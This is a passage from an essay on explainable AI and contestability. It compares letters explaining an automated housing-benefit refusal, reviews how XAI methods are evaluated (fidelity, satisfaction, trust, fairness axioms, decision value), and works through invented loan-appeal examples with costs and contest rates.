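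*Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI systems that explain a decision, take feedback, update the explanation and refer problems to the people responsible for oversight. It is a position paper without an experiment. The feedback stage is risky because a system that learns from complaints could learn to write explanations that prompt fewer of them. Overseers would therefore need to see the original complaints as well as the updated explanations.

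*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) holds that transparency can help people both understand public decisions and shape the processes behind them. Deployed systems in which decision subjects helped set the standard for explanations are hard to find. The closest example is probably the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, but the customer changed the standard through a lawsuit rather than by taking part in the design.

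### A benefits refusal, before and after

An invented example shows how these ideas could change a letter. A city uses an automated system to estimate the income of people who claim housing benefit. One claimant receives this:

> We have refused your claim for housing benefit because your income is above the limit. You would have qualified if your income had been €70 a month lower. You may apply again if your circumstances change.

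Many letters are worse than this one. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which describes an experiment on choosing when to claim US Social Security benefits, calls explanations that add no information "placebic". A letter saying only that the claimant did not meet the conditions would be placebic. This one gives her an accurate counterfactual, and she might respond by working fewer hours, even though the system had counted as income €360 that her sister lent her for the rent.

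A better letter might read:

> We have refused your claim for housing benefit. A computer system estimated your income, and Maria Lind, a caseworker, approved the refusal. The system put your income at €1,520 a month, which is above the limit of €1,450. It averaged all payments into your account over three months, including €360 from J. Berg on 12 January. Without that payment, the average would be €1,400 and you would qualify. The system cannot tell a loan or a gift from earnings. Last year, 200 people challenged refusals that involved money from family or friends, and we changed 120 of those decisions. If this payment was not income, you can phone us, write to us or come in. A different caseworker will listen to you and can change the decision. The Tenants' Advice Centre can help you for free. The city council set the limit and chose to count all payments in order to find undeclared earnings.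 You can read its reasons, and the results for different groups, at any library. You can question councillors at the public review in May.

| What the new letter adds | The critique it answers |
|---|---|
| The payment, and how the system counted it | Jacovi and colleagues: people fill gaps in an explanation with wrong guesses |
| The system's inability to recognise a loan | Ehsan and colleagues: people cannot challenge a weakness they do not know about |
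| The number of decisions that staff changed | Ehsan and Riedl: people need to know what others did with the AI's output |
| A hearing with someone who can change the decision | Klumbytė and colleagues: an explanation should let people answer back |
| Free independent help | Karusala and colleagues: clear information is rarely enough on its own |
| The council's choices, and a chance to question them | Pamuk: a counterfactual steers people towards changing themselves |

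The letter does not explain why the claimant had to borrow money for rent, a structural question that the advice centre is better placed to investigate.

If staff reverse 60% of the refusals that people challenge, as in the letter, the city should change how the system counts payments from relatives. That would be a better remedy than disclosure, because some people who never complained have probably lost money they were owed. Participants in the seamful XAI study likewise thought a list of seams could help the team repair what it can and warn users about the rest.

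### Objections to designing this way

The city could consult claimants about the letter and then ignore them. Dhar and colleagues warn against such token participation. Publishing each request with the city's answer would make ignoring claimants more embarrassing, and a panel of claimants with the power to delay a new letter would have more influence. But even that panel would achieve little if it could discuss only the letter's wording and not the decision to count loans as income. The panel also could not speak for everyone, because people with time to attend meetings may differ from those without it. The elected council should therefore probably keep the final say on how much to spend on benefits.

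Expense is a more immediate obstacle. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice*, based on surveys and interviews with 59 people who build AI systems, found low motivation and few incentives for transparency. Suppose the city refuses 10,000 claims a year, and the new letter raises the share that people challenge from 8% to 20%. At €60 per review, the 1,200 extra reviews would cost €72,000. The city would also pay more in benefits, but it should not count those payments as a cost of explaining, because it already owed the money. If the city could not afford the reviews, it could reduce the need for them by correcting how it counts income.

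Some officials will worry that claimants will exploit what they learn. Someone who knows that the system counts bank transfers could ask relatives to give cash instead, or describe wages from an undeclared job as a loan. Caseworkers can ask for evidence in doubtful cases, and the city can explain what counts as income without revealing how it detects false claims. Secrecy would not stop the best-informed claimants, who can learn the rules from friends or advisers. The objection is stronger for systems that look for fraud, because knowing which patterns raise suspicion could help people avoid detection. But even there, the Dutch childcare scandal showed that secrecy can hide an agency's mistakes.

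An organisation can turn any critique into a checklist, and this is the hardest objection to design around. The city could include every item in the table above and never reconsider the system. The philosopher Vilém Flusser compared design to weaving a carpet, in which the pattern hides the threads. A well-designed tool likewise lets people use it without thinking about how it works, but a critic wants them to think about how it works. In a few years, caseworkers might send the sentence about loans automatically, and they and the claimants might come to see the problem as unavoidable, although the council could have fixed it.

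Technology companies have tried to make critique part of their work by hiring ethicists and paying outside firms to audit their products for bias. These ethicists and auditors can find particular faults, but they are in a weak position to ask whether the company should make the product at all. Designers can do more to invite that question. Since the 1990s, Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby have practised "critical design", making objects that prompt people to ask how everyday life could be different. A benefits office could borrow the idea by making every public review consider what its AI system is for and whether to abandon it.

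Critique also needs people whom the organisation does not pay or control. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube employee, wrote a program to track which videos the site recommended. He concluded that the site favoured divisive and sensational ones, and he did not need access to the algorithm to do this. The Tenants' Advice Centre could do something similar by collecting claimants' letters and counting how many refusals depended on money from a relative.

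## Evaluating explanations by what people can do with them

Researchers who evaluate explanations seldom find out what people did after reading them, although an advice centre that collects refusal letters can. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It found that 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the language model agreed with the researchers' own answers in 88% of a small sample. User studies are more common in human-computer interaction research. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), citing an earlier survey, lists satisfaction and the joint performance of people and AI as the most common measures.

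### Four common tests

Fidelity scores put a number on faithfulness. For example, LIME approximates a model's behaviour near one applicant with a simple weighted sum, g. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give its error as the average of

(g(z) − p̂(z))²,

where z stands for imaginary applicants similar to the real one and p̂(z) is the model's estimate of their chance of repaying. Nothing in the formula depends on whether people would really repay, so an exact copy of a bad model gets a perfect score. Fidelity tests can also disagree. One scrambles the model and checks that the explanation changes, while another alters the inputs that the explanation calls important and checks that the prediction changes. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method may pass some of these tests and fail others.

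A tenant who knows exactly how the bank counts house moves could predict its decisions and would therefore score perfectly on simulatability, but would still have no way to dispute the rule.

Satisfaction scores come from questionnaires such as the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reproduces. People rate eight statements on a five-point scale, including that the explanation "seems complete" and is "useful to my goals", but none of the statements is about disputing a result.

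The experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* shows how little satisfaction ratings can reveal. Its 189 participants practised choosing the best age to claim Social Security, then took a test. During practice, some got placebic explanations, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". Others got useful explanations that gave a reason, such as that people with long lives should file later to get larger monthly payments, and the rest got none. In the test, the average error per choice was 2.52 years with useful explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.87 with none. Yet the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants' ratings of how well the practice had prepared them were more informative, since those who felt better prepared tended to make smaller errors, but these ratings did not clearly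 separate the two kinds of explanation either.

Trust scores have a further problem, because higher trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions from past studies, including whether an application "enhances my trust in AI predictions". In a loan-approval experiment, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports that average trust rose from 2.98 without an explanation to 4.22 with an interactive one. Explanations influenced novices most, while experts adjusted their trust to the quality of the system. A lender could therefore raise its trust score mainly by reassuring the customers least able to check its explanations.

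### Explanations that work equally well for everyone

Averages can also hide differences between groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey of more than 300 publications, proposes a general condition for fair explanations:

P(E(X) | relevant features, A = a) = P(E(X) | relevant features, A = b).

Here E(X) is the explanation and A is a protected attribute, such as sex. Among people with the same relevant features, the mix of explanations should be the same for men and women. The survey adds five axioms that a fair explanation system should satisfy.

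| Axiom | Formula | What it requires of a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Process consistency | If d(x, x′) ≤ δ, then ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ ε(δ) | Similar applicants from different groups get similar explanations |
| Counterfactual stability | E(x; A = a) ≈ E(x; A = b) | An applicant's explanation would stay the same if only their sex were different |
| Distributional parity | W(explanations in group a, explanations in group b) ≤ ε | The overall mix of explanations is similar in each group (W is a distance between two distributions) |
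| Actionability symmetry | Average c(x) in group a ≈ average c(x) in group b | Getting from refusal to approval costs each group about the same (c is the cost) |
| Epistemic accessibility | None yet | People in every group are equally able to understand, contest and act on explanations |

The first three axioms compare explanations with each other, and a bank could satisfy them by concealing discrimination. If its model penalises women but its letters never mention sex, the letters can pass the test of counterfactual stability, while an honest letter telling a woman that her sex counted against her would fail. According to the survey, passing these tests would not show that the model is fair either, because fairwashing can hide unfairness from any tool that only queries a model from outside.

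Distributional parity can also conflict with faithfulness. If a bank's female applicants have shorter careers than its male ones, accurate letters will mention career length to more women. A failure on this axiom might therefore reflect a difference in people's lives rather than a fault in the letters.

The general condition depends on which features count as relevant. The survey excludes protected attributes and their proxies, but someone has to decide what counts as a proxy. If the bank may treat house moves as relevant, it can meet the condition by sending the same letter to everyone who has moved twice, without defending the rule.

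The fifth axiom is closest to the critics' concerns. According to the survey, explanations should "function equally for all recipients". Identical wording does not guarantee this. Two groups may have to make the same change to get a loan, but one may be unable to. People who have experienced discrimination by automated systems may reasonably distrust even an accurate explanation.

To check for such differences, the survey recommends a six-step audit. The first four steps are automated and form the minimum for any system. Only the last step, which the survey recommends for high-stakes decisions, involves people from the affected groups. It measures whether they understand the main reason for a decision, whether they think it is fair, and whether they know how to contest it. The survey calls the last measure a "contestation rate", but people who know how to contest a decision may still be too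 afraid to try.

### What an explanation is worth, and to whom

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes judging an explanation by how much it improves a decision. The evaluator first specifies the possible actions a, the unknown state of the world s, how likely each state is, and a payoff u(a, s) for each combination of action and state. For a doctor considering a biopsy, the state is whether the patient has the disease.

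The best average payoff that anyone could get from information V is

R(V) = average over v of [ maxₐ E(u(a, s) | V = v) ].

If R(∅) is the best payoff without any information about the individual case, and X is all the information about it, the most that an explanation could add is

Δ = R(X) − R(∅).

A perfectly rational person who already had X would gain nothing from an explanation, because the tool calculates it from X and the model's output. An explanation helps only because real people overlook things or reason badly. Its actual value therefore has to come from an experiment:

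behavioural value = average payoff with the explanation − average payoff without it.

Guo and colleagues used these formulas to reanalyse two earlier experiments, with accuracy as the payoff. When people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, highlighting words that LIME identified as important raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from the information in the highlights. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by 2 points at most. People could already do this well, and the explanations contained little information that people had missed. Without the first formula, a researcher might have blamed the explanations for the small effect, even though the task left almost no room for them to help.

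This is clearly better than asking people whether they are satisfied, but the result depends on whose payoffs the evaluator uses. In the biopsy example, a biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing no biopsy is worth 0.5 either way, on the grounds that nobody then observes whether the patient was ill. Missing a disease therefore has the same payoff as correctly leaving a healthy patient alone, and a patient would be unlikely to agree with that. A bank could similarly give every refused loan the same payoff, because it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

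Guo and colleagues recognise that payoffs can be uncertain. Doctors may, for example, consider a missed diagnosis worse in a young patient than in an old one. For such cases they calculate the smallest value that an explanation could have across a wide range of payoffs:

robust Δ = min over μ of [ R(X) − R(∅) ],

where μ is how sure someone must be before switching from one action to the other. This protects against misjudging how bad each mistake is. It does not add an action that the evaluator left out, such as contesting the decision.

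Jessica Hullman's blog post about the proposal, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, mentions someone who has been refused a loan and must decide whether to put effort into changing the application. Nothing in the mathematics prevents another evaluator from giving the same person the choice of appealing. A reader of the post raised a related problem. A loan officer might learn that the AI rejected an applicant for lower job security due to being transgender, and approve the loan for that reason. If the payoff is repayment alone, this could count as a worse decision. Hullman replied that a fuller theory should also cover cases where the evaluator has specified the wrong problem.

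Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise want evaluations to begin with a purpose. They argue that researchers have developed methods before defining what an explanation is for, which makes results hard to compare. Their checklist asks for a precise goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a suitable test of faithfulness, a real use, and a trial with the intended users in the intended setting. They consider the objection that deep learning also succeeded long before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning researchers could measure their progress by accuracy, whereas explainability has no comparable measure.

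They also want researchers to specify who may act on an explanation and what that person may change. This would show when people lack power without giving them any. For example, a bank could meet the requirement by stating that applicants may change only their own behaviour.

### One hundred refusals

The choice of measure can change which explanation looks better, as an invented example shows. A bank tests two explanations on comparable groups of 100 people who were refused loans, 20 of them wrongly in each group. Explanation A is a friendly letter with one piece of advice. Explanation B lists the data the bank used and the weaknesses of its model. People rate their satisfaction with A at 4.5 out of 5 and with B at 3.6. But of the 20 people wrongly refused in each group, 2 contest the decision after reading A and 12 after reading B.

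Some people will also contest correct refusals. Suppose 2 of the other 80 people, whose refusals were correct, do so after getting letter A, and 18 after getting letter B. For comparison, suppose letter C states only that one refusal in five is wrong, and everyone who gets it contests.

Assume a review always reaches the right answer. It costs the applicant €50 in time and the bank €100 in staffing. Overturning a wrong refusal is worth €1,000 to the applicant and earns the bank €150 in interest.

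| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Wrong refusals contested | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Correct refusals contested | 2 of 80 | 18 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Contests that succeed | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Gap between the two contest rates | 7.5 points | 37.5 points | 0 points |
| Net gain to applicants | €1,800 | €10,500 | €15,000 |
| Net gain to the bank | −€100 | −€1,200 | −€7,000 |
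| Net gain to both | €1,700 | €9,300 | €8,000 |

A scores best on the bank's payoff, satisfaction and the success rate of contests, although it leaves 18 mistakes uncorrected. C would look best if we counted only the wrong refusals that people contested, but it also sends 80 people through a pointless appeal. B is best at helping people tell whether their own refusal was wrong, as the gap between the contest rates shows. It also produces the largest total gain, but adding the bank's and applicants' gains together assumes that a euro matters as much to the bank as to the applicant.

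C leaves applicants better off overall than B because appeals are cheap and one refusal in five is wrong. In Guo and colleagues' terms, C achieves R(∅), which is €150 per applicant, because people can decide to appeal without knowing anything about their own case. With perfect information, only the 20 wrongly refused people would appeal, and applicants would gain €19,000, or €190 each. The bank would also gain €1,000. The bank's interests therefore conflict less with the applicants' when an explanation is very good than when it is mediocre.

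The bank's own records would make A look even better than it is. With A, the bank would see four appeals and two mistakes, and might conclude that its refusals were nearly always right. Somebody would have to review the 96 uncontested refusals to find the other 18 mistakes. A random sample of 25 would probably include four or five wrong ones.

The example also assumes that everyone agrees on which refusals are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues define a decision as correct if it follows the bank's own policy of approving applicants whose true chance of repaying, given their features, exceeds a threshold. The bank relies on recorded data and an estimate of that chance, so an applicant can show that the data are wrong or that the estimate is unreliable. One sign of an unreliable estimate is disagreement among models that the bank had equally good reason to use. If 30% of such models would lead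 to approval, the chance that a refusal is wrong is at least about 30%. An applicant can also present evidence that the model did not use.

This definition deliberately leaves out disputes about the policy itself. Some of the 18 people who contest "correct" refusals after reading B may be tenants who object to the bank taking house moves into account at all. Recording their appeals as mistakes would treat the bank's rule as beyond question. Evaluators should therefore record why people appealed and report objections to the rule separately from misunderstandings of it.

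### What to record

Evaluators who took power into account would first state who chose the measure and what they wanted from the explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. For 59% of them, enhancing trust was a goal, while 9% had the goal of complying with regulations. A team that sets out to increase trust will naturally measure trust, and may never notice that people have stopped complaining about real mistakes. In John-Mathews's experiment, the explanation that drew the fewest objections to a sexist refusal was the one that left out gender.

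The record would also describe the people in the study and what they stood to lose. The participants in *Beyond Satisfaction* lived in the United States, were mostly aged 25 to 44 and had approval ratings of at least 98% on the recruitment website. Few were close to claiming Social Security. This sample suits a test of learning, but people who earn money by satisfying strangers' requests may be less inclined than most to contest a decision. Peters and Carman earlier found that the breadth of researchers' conclusions was only weakly related to the size of their samples, so recording who took part would help readers judge how far a result applies.

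Rates of contestation and reversal should be broken down by group. Suppose that the 20 wrongly refused applicants are 10 tenants and 10 homeowners. One person in each group contests with A, compared with three tenants and nine homeowners with B. B is less equal, but tenants are three times as likely to contest with it, so the bank should keep B and find out what stops the other seven tenants. Equality matters, but it isn't enough, because an explanation that is useless to everyone is also equal. Real evaluations would need many more cases, because one tenant more or less changes the tenants' rate by ten percentage points.

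Finally, evaluators should record whether the bank changed its system. If all 12 successful appeals resulted from the same fault, correcting it would prevent similar refusals next year, including those of people who would never have appealed. The contestation rate might then fall, and an evaluator who looked only at that rate would think the explanation had become worse, even though it had helped to get the fault corrected.

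### Whether this measures explanations or institutions

One could object that this approach makes an explanation's rating depend on what the institution does. People contest more decisions when appeals are free, advisers are available and staff listen. An excellent explanation could have a reversal rate of zero because a bank ignores every appeal.

Random assignment answers part of the objection. If a bank randomly sends A to some applicants and B to others, and the same appeals office handles both groups, any difference beyond chance in how many people contest must come from the letters. The bank can also vary the help it offers. Suppose a free adviser raises the number of wrong refusals contested from 2 to 4 with A, and from 12 to 18 with B. Switching from A to B then adds 10 contests without an adviser and 14 with one. B's advantage is larger when applicants have an adviser, so no single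 figure describes it in every setting.

Evaluators can also examine the information apart from what people do with it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that an institution revoke a decision. They say "as a basis" because success also depends on background conditions, such as legal safeguards. They require evidence strong enough to trigger a review, but not necessarily strong enough to overturn the decision. An independent panel could read each letter and judge whether it meets that standard, without involving the bank's appeals office.

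The panel would find some faults that no institution could make up for later. In an example from Huang and Grote, a rejected job applicant would have got an interview as a white man, but not if only their race or only their gender had been different. An applicant told only that neither change alone would have helped would have no evidence of discrimination, however fair the appeals process was. Checking every combination of n such characteristics takes 2ⁿ − 1 comparisons, or 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own, which would make cherry-picking harder.

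The objection does hold for reversals and changes to the rules, which depend heavily on the institution. A researcher comparing the quality of letters A and B should not mark B down because the bank rejects every appeal. But a regulator checking whether the bank's explanations give customers a real chance to correct a mistake should report that every appeal failed, even if customers rated the letters 4.5 out of 5.
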